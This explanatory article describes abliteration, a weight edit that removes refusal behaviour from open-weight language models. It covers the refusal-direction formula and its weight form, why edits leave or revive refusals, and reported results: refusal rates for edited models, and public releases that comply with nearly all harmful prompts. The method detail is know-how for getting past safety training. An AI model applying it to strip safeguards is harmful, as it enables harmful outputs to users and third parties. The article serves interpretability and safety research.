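# Refusals that remain or return after abliteration of open-weight language models

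## How abliteration works and what counts as a leftover refusal

Abliteration is an edit to a language model's weights that suppresses its refusals without ordinary retraining. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how a model turns input text into output text. Developers such as Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models, run them privately and alter them, and the developer cannot see what happens to the downloaded copies.

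Abliterated models are now common. Hugging Face, a large model-hosting site, listed over 6,000 in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Many such listings are copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey that also covers other ways of removing refusals, counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the site between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models.

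10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj that profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests in safety tests. It is unclear why they did not comply with the rest. The original model may have held refusal in more than one place, and the edit reached only some of them. Or perhaps it held refusal in one place, and the edit was sloppy or the refusals were miscounted.

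### Where refusal comes from

After its first round of training, a model simply continues text. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes the stages in which developers usually add refusal. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example instructions with good answers, including refusals of harmful instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and adjusts the language model to earn a higher reward while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier version. Direct preference optimisation gets a similar result from the same kind of preference pairs without a reward model.

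These methods all change the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its grammar and knowledge of chemistry. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add separate input and output filters, but those filters are not included when someone downloads the weights.

Training rewards refusal but doesn't specify how the network should produce it, so researchers have to look for the mechanism afterwards. Most look in the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector of activations, thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. A particular pattern across the vector's numbers is a direction in a space of thousands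 of dimensions, and much research relies on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as such directions.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied that hypothesis to refusal in 13 open-source chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they compared the residual stream on harmful instructions with the residual stream on harmless ones, and took the difference of the two averages:

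d = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as the plain fact of being an instruction, cancels in the subtraction. Dividing d by its own length gives a vector r of length 1, the estimated refusal direction. The dot product r·x measures how much of this direction an activation x contains, and the edit takes exactly that much away:

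x' = x − r(r·x)

Since r has length 1, r·x' = r·x − r·x = 0. So x' has no component along r and is otherwise the same as x.

Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it induced refusal. Together, the two results show that the direction helps cause refusal and does not merely accompany it.

The same projection can be applied to weights. A layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, and replacing W with W' = W − r rᵀW stops the matrix from writing anything along r. The residual stream is a sum of such contributions, and projecting a sum is the same as summing the projections, so editing every matrix that writes to the stream has the same effect as removing the component along r from the activations at every step. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two forms as mathematically identical in effect but as different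 threats, because the activation version requires control of the running program, while the weight version persists in the model itself. The weight version is the original, single-direction form of abliteration.

Some later methods remove several directions, and others don't use directions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares direction-based edits with Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which adjusts many dimensions of each targeted matrix so that its outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones. A higher-rank edit like this can't fail by misidentifying a refusal direction, but it can still fail in other ways, such as by overfitting the prompts used to build it.

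Abliterated models have shown leftover refusals from the beginning. Arditi and colleagues found that their edited 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fulfilled 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), but only 22.6% with Llama-2's default system prompt. The weights and the edit were the same in both cases, and the system prompt made most of the difference. The model may have a second route to refusal that depends on following written instructions. Another possibility is that the edit removed too little of the ordinary refusal signal. The researchers described their way of extracting the refusal direction as "likely not optimal", and a poor estimate might leave enough of that signal for the system prompt to trigger refusals.

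### A toy model with one mechanism

A small worked case shows how far a poor estimate can go. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the model computes one refusal signal,

s = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂,

and refuses whenever s is above 2. There is one mechanism and no backup. The true refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6), but the person making the edit estimates it as r = (1, 0), about 37 degrees off. The edit therefore sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second alone.

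One harmful prompt has activation (3, 4). Its signal before the edit is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so the original model refuses. The edit changes the activation to (0, 4) and lowers the signal to 2.4, but the edited model still refuses. Another harmful prompt has activation (3, 2). The edit lowers its signal from 3.6 to 1.2, and the edited model complies.

A single imperfect edit removed some refusals and left others, with no second mechanism involved. If the edit had removed (0.8, 0.6) instead, the signal would have been zero for every prompt. After the actual edit the signal is 0.6x₂, so the model refuses exactly the prompts whose second coordinate is above 3.33. If that coordinate happened to be high for questions about weapons and low for questions about fraud, the edited model would refuse the weapons questions and answer the fraud questions. An observer could easily conclude that the developer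 had built a separate safeguard for weapons. A pattern by topic is therefore weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems.

### What counts as a refusal

Before asking why refusals remain, one has to decide which answers are refusals, and researchers draw the line in different places.

An outright refusal is the easiest kind to identify: the model says it will not do what the user asked, and does not do it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,200 responses from 16 models and found that some announce a refusal but then provide the content, while others agree to help but don't provide it. The study therefore classified each response by what it delivered. Two annotators working separately on 100 responses agreed every time on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. This suggests that people can apply the definition consistently, although the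 study used unedited models, and edited ones can produce odder text.

A disclaimer is a warning attached to a real answer. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used a rubric to instruct an automatic judge (a separate language model that labels answers) not to count a brief safety or legal warning as refusal if the rest of the answer is substantial. This seems right for edited models, because a model that says something is illegal and then explains it in full is no longer refusing, even if it still uses the language of refusal.

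A deflection contains no refusal wording but doesn't answer the question either. The rubric by García-Ferrero and colleagues lists twelve kinds of refusal, and most of them are forms of evasion, such as sanitising the task, being extremely vague, lecturing or feigning ignorance. In one of their examples, a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the response describes New Year lanterns, dancers and dumpling stalls without mentioning the protests. Under the rubric, the judge must also distinguish evasion from a real gap in the model's knowledge, which can be hard to do from the text alone.

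Half-answers, which fall between refusal and compliance, cause the most confusion, partly because papers define "partial compliance" differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and groups it with the refusals. Li and colleagues use it for a response that delivers a recognisable part of what the user wanted. A vague, friendly non-answer would count as partial compliance under the first definition but could well count as non-compliance under the second. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) avoids this problem by recording how much of the request the whole response fulfils (none, part or all) and giving a separate label to answers that offer a substitute of the model's own choosing.

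The edit itself can also cause empty or broken answers. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) explains that projecting out a direction does not guarantee that the resulting vector is in a meaningful part of activation space. Harmless prompts may normally have a nonzero value along r, in which case forcing that value to zero on every activation puts the network in a state that rarely or never occurred in training. The same paper reports that Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense after this edit.

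A model damaged by abliteration may answer a harmful request with nonsense, which neither helps the user nor reflects a decision to decline. García-Ferrero and colleagues include nonsense among their twelve kinds of refusal. Young's 2026 study puts empty, repetitive or largely unprintable responses in a separate class that it counts as not refused, but its main refusal rate uses the judge's label for every response, including these. A badly damaged model's refusal rate could therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the counting rule. When studying how models store refusal, it is best to count broken text as neither refusal nor compliance.

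### Refusals that remain and refusals that return

A residual refusal is one that the edited model still gives to a harmful request. The residual refusal rate, following Young, is the share of harmful test prompts, none of which were used to make the edit, that the model still refuses.

A re-emerging refusal is absent at first and appears later. It may appear in the reasoning that some models write before they answer, partway through a long answer, or several turns into a conversation. Further training after the edit can also bring refusals back. The scheme in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* has a field for mid-answer refusals, which applies only if the response gives some of the requested content, not just an opening "Sure", before it declines.

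Short tests miss these cases. The search that Young used to choose among candidate edits checked only the first 100 tokens of each response for refusal phrases. His final evaluation covered up to 512 tokens, with written reasoning switched off. These choices are sensible for comparing many models under equal conditions, but they exclude refusals that start after token 512 or appear in the reasoning.

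A badly edited refusal mechanism can start producing refusals again when the context changes, without any backup mechanism switching on. In the toy model, suppose an edited model begins its answer at (0, 2), with a signal of 1.2, and complies. As the answer fills with harmful detail, the second coordinate rises to 4, the signal reaches 2.4, and the model stops and declines.

### Four explanations

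The leftovers have four main candidate explanations, and more than one may be at work in the same model.

The explanation with the largest consequences is redundancy, in which several mechanisms in the model can produce refusal and the edit disabled only some of them. Finding several refusal directions does not establish this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused. Redundancy could also take the form of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a part that an edit has disabled. Researchers have seen self-repair in other ablation studies, and Young names it as a possible reason why some releases resist editing, but he did not measure it in the models he edited.

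An incomplete edit would also leave refusals. The edit may skip some of the matrices that write to the residual stream, or weaken the direction without removing it. Some models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, also rescale each layer's output after the edited matrix and before the residual stream, and multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. These factors can undo the projection. In the toy model, the output (0.6, −0.8) has no component along the true direction (0.8, 0.6). Halving its second coordinate gives (0.6, −0.4), which has a component of 0.24 along that direction. Young points out that direction-based edits were incomplete for this reason on four of the eight larger models in his study.

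The flaw in the original toy example is a badly estimated direction. The difference of averages captures everything that separates the two sets of prompts, and harmful prompts may differ from harmless ones in subject and phrasing as well as in harm. Evidence also suggests that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so the difference can mix the two. The choice of harmless prompts strongly affects the result. In work by Petrov that Young cites, matching the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic produced no working refusal direction.

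The remaining possible explanation for a leftover refusal is faulty counting. The easiest way to measure refusal is a keyword count, which searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Young used one in a 2025 comparison of abliteration tools, with example markers including "illegal" and "unethical", and warned of errors in both directions. A keyword count can mark an answer as a refusal when it mentions the law but still helps, and it misses refusals in unusual words. Judges read for meaning and often disagree with keyword counts, but they also make mistakes.

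Apart from counting, the other three can produce exactly the same behaviour. The table shows each of them applied to the two toy prompts. For redundancy, the model has two separate detectors instead of the single signal. It refuses if the first coordinate is above 2 or the second is above 3, and the edit completely removes the first coordinate.

| Explanation | Prompt at (3, 4) | Prompt at (3, 2) |
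|---|---|---|
| Badly estimated direction | Signal falls from 4.8 to 2.4: refuses | Signal falls from 3.6 to 1.2: complies |
| Incomplete edit (true direction, half removed) | Signal falls from 4.8 to 2.4: refuses | Signal falls from 3.6 to 1.8: complies |
| Redundancy (two detectors, one removed) | Second detector still reads 4: refuses | Second detector reads 2: complies |

Telling these rows apart requires looking inside the edited model, at least in principle a sufficient test, because a list of the prompts it refuses is not enough. If the edit was incomplete, some of the targeted direction will still be present in the residual stream. If the estimate was poor, removing some other single direction would end the refusals, as removing (0.8, 0.6) does in the toy model. With two detectors, no single direction is enough, because whichever one an edit removes, some activations will still set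 off at least one detector.

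## How much refusal is left in ten edited models

Comparing different edits of the same model helps explain why some refusals remain, which can't be determined from one edit alone. Every edit starts from the same weights, so if one leaves half the refusals and another leaves almost none, the difference must come from the edits. Young's 2026 study makes this comparison on ten models. It also tests a popular explanation for the remaining refusals, that newer models store refusal more redundantly than older ones.

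Philipp Weidmann, who developed the higher-rank edit called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, reported that older models are usually easy to edit, but that removing directions "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. This would make sense if newer safety training spread refusal over more dimensions. Young tested two predictions: that the newer model of each pair would keep more refusal after every kind of edit, and that the higher-rank edit would lose less of its effect on newer models than direction-based edits would.

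### The models, the edits and the test

Young paired an older and a newer release from each of four families: Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI) and Mistral Small (Mistral). These eight models have between 22 and 32 billion parameters. He added a fifth pair of smaller Qwen models, with 7 and 4 billion parameters. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

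Young edited all ten models in four ways. The plain single-direction edit removes the difference of averages described earlier. An adjusted version first takes out the part of that direction that harmless prompts share, then removes the rest while keeping the overall scale of the weights. The four-direction edit groups harmful prompts into four clusters and removes a direction for each. The higher-rank edit is Weidmann's Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. On the small pair, Young also tried a fifth edit, using a direction found in a different representation of the model's activations. It left more refusal than any other edit of those two models, 52.6% on the older and 73.8% on the newer.

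For each combination of model and edit, an automated search made 100 attempts. Among the attempts that did not change the model's behaviour too much, it kept the one with the fewest refusals, counted by keyword on a set of tuning prompts. Young measured the change in behaviour by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, on the first token of the model's answers to harmless prompts. All his results are relative to the fixed number of attempts and the fixed limit on change.

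The final test used 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the search. Of these, 772 came from four public safety benchmarks and 200 from Young's collection of requests for malicious code. WildGuard, a language model trained to moderate other models' output, labelled every answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Plain single-direction | Adjusted single-direction | Four-direction | Higher-rank |
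|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (older) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
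| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (older) | 72.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (newer) | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 |

### The same model under different edits

In most rows of the table, refusal is high after one edit and low after another. On Qwen2.5-32B, the plain edit left 47.4% and the adjusted edit 3.9%, although both remove only one direction per layer (the search could choose a different one for each layer). Removing four directions left 42.7%. A backup mechanism that no single-direction edit could disable would have kept the model refusing after the adjusted edit too, so most of the 47.4% reflects a weakness of the plain edit. The same is true of OLMo-2-32B, where the plain edit left 33.5% and the adjusted edit 3.6%.

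Gemma-4-31B is the extreme case. The plain edit failed, leaving the model refusing 90.1% of the prompts, compared with 89.3% before the edit. In the search, every attempt that brought refusals below 98 on the 100 tuning prompts moved the model at least thirty times further than the limit allowed. The higher-rank edit left refusals on only 0.6% of the prompts, about six out of 972, so testing the plain edit alone would have made the model look almost completely resistant to abliteration when it was not.

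The adjusted single-direction edit left the least refusal on five of the ten models, the higher-rank edit on four and the four-direction edit on one. With the best edit for each model, only Gemma-2-27B still refused more than a fifth of the prompts.

### Do newer models store refusal more redundantly?

The OLMo pair fits the idea best. The two original models refused almost equally often, at 83.2% and 84.1% of prompts. After the adjusted single-direction edit, the older model refused 3.6% and the newer one 65.0%. Only the newer edited model refused on 599 prompts, and only the older one on two. The plain and four-direction edits also left more refusal on the newer model, but the higher-rank edit left slightly less on the newer model (10.8%) than on the older one (13.3%). These results are roughly what one would expect if Olmo-3.1-32B spread refusal over more dimensions than a few directions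 can cover.

One would also expect this result if the refusal direction were just harder to estimate in Olmo-3.1-32B. A higher-rank edit doesn't need that estimate, so it would succeed in either case. The four-direction edit did better than the adjusted single-direction edit on this model, but four tries are also more likely than one to include a good direction. Young mentions varied refusal wording in training as a possible cause, but did not measure how many dimensions refusal occupies in either model.

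The other pairs fit less well. Before editing, the newer Mistral Small refused 17.9 points more than the older one, but after editing the two refused at nearly the same rate. Three of the four edits left slightly less refusal on the newer model, so its refusals were, if anything, easier to remove.

In the Gemma pair, the plain edit left 16.4 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, but that is the edit that failed. The two models did not differ significantly after the adjusted and four-direction edits, and the higher-rank edit left 26.0 points less refusal in the newer one.

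The Qwen results go against the second prediction. The higher-rank edit should have been least affected by refusal spreading over more directions, but its refusal rate rose from 6.1% on the older large model to 40.4% on the newer one, the biggest increase of any edit in the pair. This result rests on a single search, and a public model made by someone else with the same method and default settings had a refusal rate of only 26.4%.

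Three of the five newer originals refused considerably more than the older ones before editing, which explains part of the increase in some pairs. Young therefore also took the prompts that each original refused and calculated the share that its edited version still refused. For the direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 percentage points higher on the newer OLMo model than on the older one. It was 13.5 points higher on the newer small Qwen model, but the uncertainty interval included zero. The changes in the other three pairs ranged from −6.6 to +6.0 points and were also indistinguishable from zero.

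Only one of the five pairs gives good evidence that the newer model resists removal of directions, and even there the cause is unknown. The models in each pair differ in more than age. For instance, the newer Qwen models use a different mix of attention mechanisms from their predecessors, and several of the newer models can process images. Any of these changes could affect how well an edit works without changing how the model stores refusal.

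### Chance in the search

Each search begins with random attempts and builds on the better ones, so a different random seed can lead to a different edit. Young repeated all ten edits of the small pair with a second seed. The judged refusal rate changed significantly in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The higher-rank edit left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer small model than in the older one with the first seed, but the gap was 0.0 with the second.

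Both runs used the same original weights and test prompts. Three of the second runs also used a smaller batch size, but neither change is related to how the models store refusal. A leftover of 20% could therefore easily have been 10% or 30% with the same model and method.

From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of one edit varies with a standard deviation of 9.15 points. A comparison of an older and a newer model involves two separate edits, so the standard deviation of the difference is

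9.15 × √2 ≈ 12.9 points,

and a difference has to exceed about 26 points to be more than twice that. Five of the sixteen comparisons in the large pairs do. Four are increases (the plain and higher-rank edits on Qwen, and the plain and adjusted edits on OLMo), and one is the decrease for the higher-rank edit on Gemma.

This calculation assumes that the noise is equally large at every level of refusal. If it is smaller near 0% and 100%, as one might expect of a percentage, only the adjusted edit's result on OLMo exceeds the threshold. Ten repeats were too few to show which assumption is better. Young ran only one seed on the large pairs, so he also had to assume that noise measured on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters applies to models several times larger.

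On each of the two small models, the choice of edit accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in refusal rates across the ten runs. Ranking edits on one model is therefore more reliable than comparing two models after one edit each.

### The choice of test prompts

Averaged over the three direction-based edits, the newer Gemma kept 4.7 points more refusal than the older one. On the 772 public prompts it actually kept 6.8 points less. On the 200 malicious-code prompts it kept 49.3 points more, and these were enough to reverse the sign of the total:

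(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) / 972 ≈ +4.7

On public benchmarks alone, Gemma's refusals would have seemed to have become slightly easier to remove. In OLMo the increase appeared in both sets, at 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts. The increase on the code prompts is small partly because many edited models refused none of them, which leaves little room for a difference.

The unedited models also differ unevenly across types of prompt. Code prompts make up about a fifth of the test but account for 52% of the average difference between older and newer unedited models in the large pairs. All four benchmarks were public before the oldest of the ten models came out, so developers may have trained later models on those prompts or on close paraphrases. A newer model could then refuse them unusually firmly without having a more robust mechanism for refusing harmful requests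 in general.

### Public releases with far less refusal

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, made from five of the same originals. Four of these refused less than his best edit of the same original. The refusal rates on Qwen3.8-27B were 1.4% against 14.0% for Young's edit, and on Olmo-3.1-32B they were 0.7% against 10.8%. The four models' average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within one point of the originals'. Their answers to harmless prompts differed more from the originals' than those of Young's models did, so their makers had in effect allowed more drift.

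In all eight higher-rank searches on the large models, and in 15 of the 24 direction-based ones, at least one attempt produced fewer keyword refusals than the winning one but changed the model too much to qualify.

Residual refusal under a fixed budget is therefore an upper bound on the minimum an edit can leave, and other edits may leave much less. The 10.8% on Olmo-3.1-32B corresponds to about 105 prompts, while the public release refused about seven, so an edit could have removed most of the additional refusals.

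Other testers have also found very little refusal left after abliteration. The company Alice (2026) found that abliterated versions of safety-trained models complied with 539 of 550 harmful requests, or 98.0%, up from 5.8%. One of the models, Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, went from refusing every prompt to answering every prompt. Alice concluded that safety training encodes refusal as a "concentrated, removable signal".

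These numbers support the claim that refusal is removable, but not that it is concentrated. An edit that changes many dimensions of many matrices could disable three separate refusal mechanisms at once, and the result would look the same as if there had been only one. A low remaining refusal rate is evidence of a single mechanism only if the edit was narrow. The 3.9% left by the adjusted edit on Qwen2.5-32B is therefore stronger evidence of a single mechanism than the 0.6% left by the higher-rank edit on Gemma-4-31B.

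### How a removed direction gets back into the residual stream

Output normalisation is a known cause of some of the remaining refusals in the Gemma and OLMo rows. In both generations of each family, this step rescales the edited matrix's output by the learned factors described in the previous section before it enters the residual stream.

The edit makes the positive and negative contributions along the removed direction cancel. If the factors then triple one coordinate and halve another, the contributions no longer cancel, and the remainder can act as a weaker refusal signal in later layers.

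Young ran a version of the adjusted single-direction edit that accounts for these factors. It left fewer refusals on all four models. The refusal rate fell by 4.2 points on the older Gemma and 19.9 on the newer one, and by 3.1 points on the older OLMo and 7.5 on the newer one. So the leak probably explains some of the remaining refusals, and more of them on the newer models.

The leak explains little of the OLMo result. With this version of the edit, Olmo-3.1-32B's refusal rate was still 57.0 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, compared with 61.4 before. The large drop on Gemma-4-31B is hard to interpret because the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing code, fell by 53 points. An edit that does so much damage may suppress refusals in ways other than closing the leak. Young did not measure the leak directly in the running models, and he did not make a corresponding version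 of the plain or four-direction edit.

### How a few coordinates can spoil the estimate

The plain edit may have failed on Gemma-4-31B for a different reason. Some coordinates of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest, whatever the prompt. The estimated refusal direction is a difference of two averages, so a small relative change in one of these coordinates can outweigh the differences in all the others.

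For illustration, suppose that refusal adds 1 to each of 100 coordinates. One further coordinate has nothing to do with refusal, and averages 5,050 on the harmful prompts and 5,000 on the harmless ones, a difference of 1%. The part of the difference vector that belongs to refusal has length √100 = 10, but the whole vector has length

√(100 × 1² + 50²) = √2600 ≈ 51.

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true refusal direction is then 10/51, or about 0.2, so the estimate is about 79 degrees off. In the toy model of the previous section, an error of 37 degrees was enough to leave some refusals in place. An edit along this estimate would mostly change the outlier coordinate, which other parts of the network may depend on. A small edit would therefore have little effect on refusals, and a large one would damage the model. The search on Gemma-4-31B gave similar results, with refusals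 falling only in attempts that changed the model a great deal.

Direction-based edits have failed in a similar way on Gemma-3, a generation that Young did not test. Mishra's September 2026 blog post *One coordinate breaks abliteration on Gemma-3*, which Young cites, attributes the failure to outlier coordinates. Young is more cautious about Gemma-4-31B because, although the learned factors in its output normalisation include outliers, so do those of Gemma-2-27B, where the plain edit had at least some effect. Outliers alone therefore don't explain why the edit failed on Gemma-4-31B but not on Gemma-2-27B, and Young did not test the cause.

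Directions with outlier coordinates can also work well. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) examined the coordinates of the estimated direction that steered refusal best in each of several models. Gemma2-2B's direction had one large positive coordinate, Phi4-Mini's had one large negative coordinate, and those of Qwen3-4B and a Mistral Small 3.2 model had outliers of both signs. A large coordinate is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad estimate, but it does harm when it reflects something other than refusal.

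### How the harmless prompts can spoil the estimate

The estimate also depends on which harmless prompts go into the second average. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) compared two sets of harmless prompts on Qwen 3.5 2B, which refused all ten test prompts before editing. The best edits reduced refusals to zero with general-purpose harmless prompts, but no edit reduced refusals below nine when the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

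Matching the prompts should give a cleaner estimate of refusal, because the topic cancels in the subtraction. Petrov argues that removing the resulting difference vector hardly disturbed the model because the vector was about ten times shorter than with unmatched prompts. This can't be right for the standard edit, which rescales the vector to length 1. A short difference could still cause trouble there, because random variation between prompts would make up a larger share of it.

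Petrov also compared the estimated directions with the activation differences between 18 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt the model refused with one on the same topic that it answered. The average match was 68.9% for directions from the general prompts and 60.2% for one set of directions from the matched prompts. Edits with the first set could end all ten refusals, while edits with the second ended none. Ten test prompts and one small model are limited evidence, and the two sets also differed in the number of directions. But both sets were tested on the same original model, so the refusals that remained with the matched prompts cannot be due to a mechanism that no direction-based edit can reach.

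### Keyword counts against the judge

All of Young's percentages depend on an automatic judge, while the search that chose the edits relied on keywords. The keyword count is about as old as abliteration. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an early online account of the work by Arditi and colleagues, used one along with a separate classifier that checked whether the answers were harmful.

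Young's data did not support his expectation that keywords would miss refusals in edited models. He had a reason to expect it, because in one practitioner's informal comparison keywords found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts where a judge found more than 33. In Young's data, keywords and the judge gave almost the same average across the 42 edited models over the first 100 tokens of each answer, the part that the search scored. For a single model, however, they differed by 7.0 points on average, in either direction.

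Keyword matching on full answers counted 8.4 points more refusals than the judge. Nearly all of the excess came from answers that reached the 512-token limit, where the gap was 17.7 points. On answers that finished earlier, keyword matching counted slightly fewer refusals than the judge. The overcount on long answers probably occurs because edited models often add a warning partway through a substantive answer, and keyword matching counts the warning as a refusal.

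Editing also made the two methods disagree more on individual answers. They gave different labels to 8% of the original models' answers and to 28% of the answers from the large edited models. A common way to summarise such figures is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the large edited models, keyword matching flagged 42.0% of answers and the judge flagged 32.3%, so chance agreement is 0.42 × 0.323 + 0.58 × 0.677 ≈ 0.53. The observed agreement was 0.72, which gives κ = 0.19/0.47 ≈ 0.40. For the original models, κ was 0.73.

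Unedited models mostly either refuse in stock phrases or help without mentioning refusal, so a list of phrases works reasonably well on them. Edited models follow this pattern less closely. On the eight public releases, keyword matching over full answers classified 22.9% of answers as refusals, while the judge classified 6.4%, and agreement between the two methods was low (kappa 0.18).

The judge, WildGuard, is probably more accurate than keyword matching, but it isn't a reliable standard either. In earlier work by Xie and colleagues, which Young cites, WildGuard reached a kappa of 0.61 against human labels, compared with 0.37 for keywords and about 0.81 for the best judges. Nobody has validated it on edited models. A second judge agreed with it well on Young's edited models, with a kappa of 0.82, but two judges can make the same mistakes. Young didn't have people check the judge's labels,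 although he estimates that checking 100 disputed answers per pair would measure an error rate near 10% to within about six percentage points.

Empty or repetitive answers made up at most 0.6% of any model's output. A separate classifier rated 75.1% of the large edited models' unrefused answers as harmful. The other answers, about a quarter, were evasive, useless or harmless for some other reason. The 512-token limit may have cut off some of these before they reached anything harmful.

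Errors in judging matter most for the lowest remaining refusal rates. The 3.6% on OLMo-2-32B is about 35 answers, and a judge that mislabelled one in thirty compliant answers as refusals would produce nearly that many. The OLMo gap is much too large to be explained by errors at that rate. One reason to doubt the gap is that the Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and trained both OLMo releases partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. But the second judge, which comes from Alibaba, found nearly the same gap for the direction-based edits, 32.3 points compared with WildGuard's 36.9.

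## Which kinds of request are still refused

Young's refusal rates average over many kinds of harmful request, so they don't show whether an edited model that refuses a fifth of the test prompts refuses a fifth of each kind, or refuses nearly everything about chemical weapons and answers most of the rest. Models also decline harmless requests, such as being asked to describe a photograph when they can only read text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* tested its edit on 100 harmful instructions, so that test doesn't show how the edit affects refusals of harmless requests.

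### Four grounds for not complying

Joad and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B) on 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks. The sets cover four reasons a model may refuse a request.

Six sets concern harm or policy: general harmful requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice that a model is not qualified to give, and a mixture of other requests that raise safety concerns. Two sets concern lack of ability. Unsupported requests are for tasks that a text model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording or drawing a portrait, while humanising requests treat the model as a person with a body and a past. Another two sets concern missing information. Incomplete requests omit something essential, and indeterminate requests have no answer that the model could work out.

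The remaining set, from the benchmark XSTest, is in practice closer to a seventh set of harmful requests. It is meant to represent mistaken caution, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to annihilate bed bugs. But Joad and colleagues took its refused prompts from the 200 that XSTest labels unsafe.

For each set they computed a refusal direction as a difference of averages, and compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They describe typical values on Gemma as 0.4 to 0.6, and the median of the 55 pairs is 0.57. The cosine is 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, but 0.23 between general harmful requests and humanising requests, and 0.13 between general harmful requests and incomplete ones. Directions from repeated samples of the same set had cosines above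 0.95 on average, so random variation between prompts can't explain the differences.

The choice of benchmark may explain some of them. The set of mixed safety concerns and all four sets on lack of ability and missing information come from the benchmark CoCoNot. The direction for mixed safety concerns is slightly closer to the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (0.72) than to that for the general harmful requests from another benchmark, WildGuardMix (0.66).

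Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because every set covers many subjects. Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing while keeping the subject the same. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests beyond the model's ability and added the resulting direction to Gemma's activations, refusals that cited lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the other five rewritings had no such effect. The directions therefore seem to reflect the reason for refusing, among other things.

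### What remains after removing a safety direction

Joad and colleagues then removed a single safety direction from the models' activations. They tested each set on 47 prompts that the unedited Gemma had refused, and used WildGuard as the judge. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused with the direction removed.

| Ground | Prompt set | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
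| Harm or policy | General harmful requests | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Harm or policy | Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Harm or policy | Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Harm or policy | Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Harm or policy | Unqualified advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Harm or policy | Mixed safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Lack of ability | Unsupported requests | 45 | 38 | 28 |
| Lack of ability | Humanising requests | 45 | 40 | 47 |
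| Missing information | Incomplete requests | 34 | 11 | 15 |
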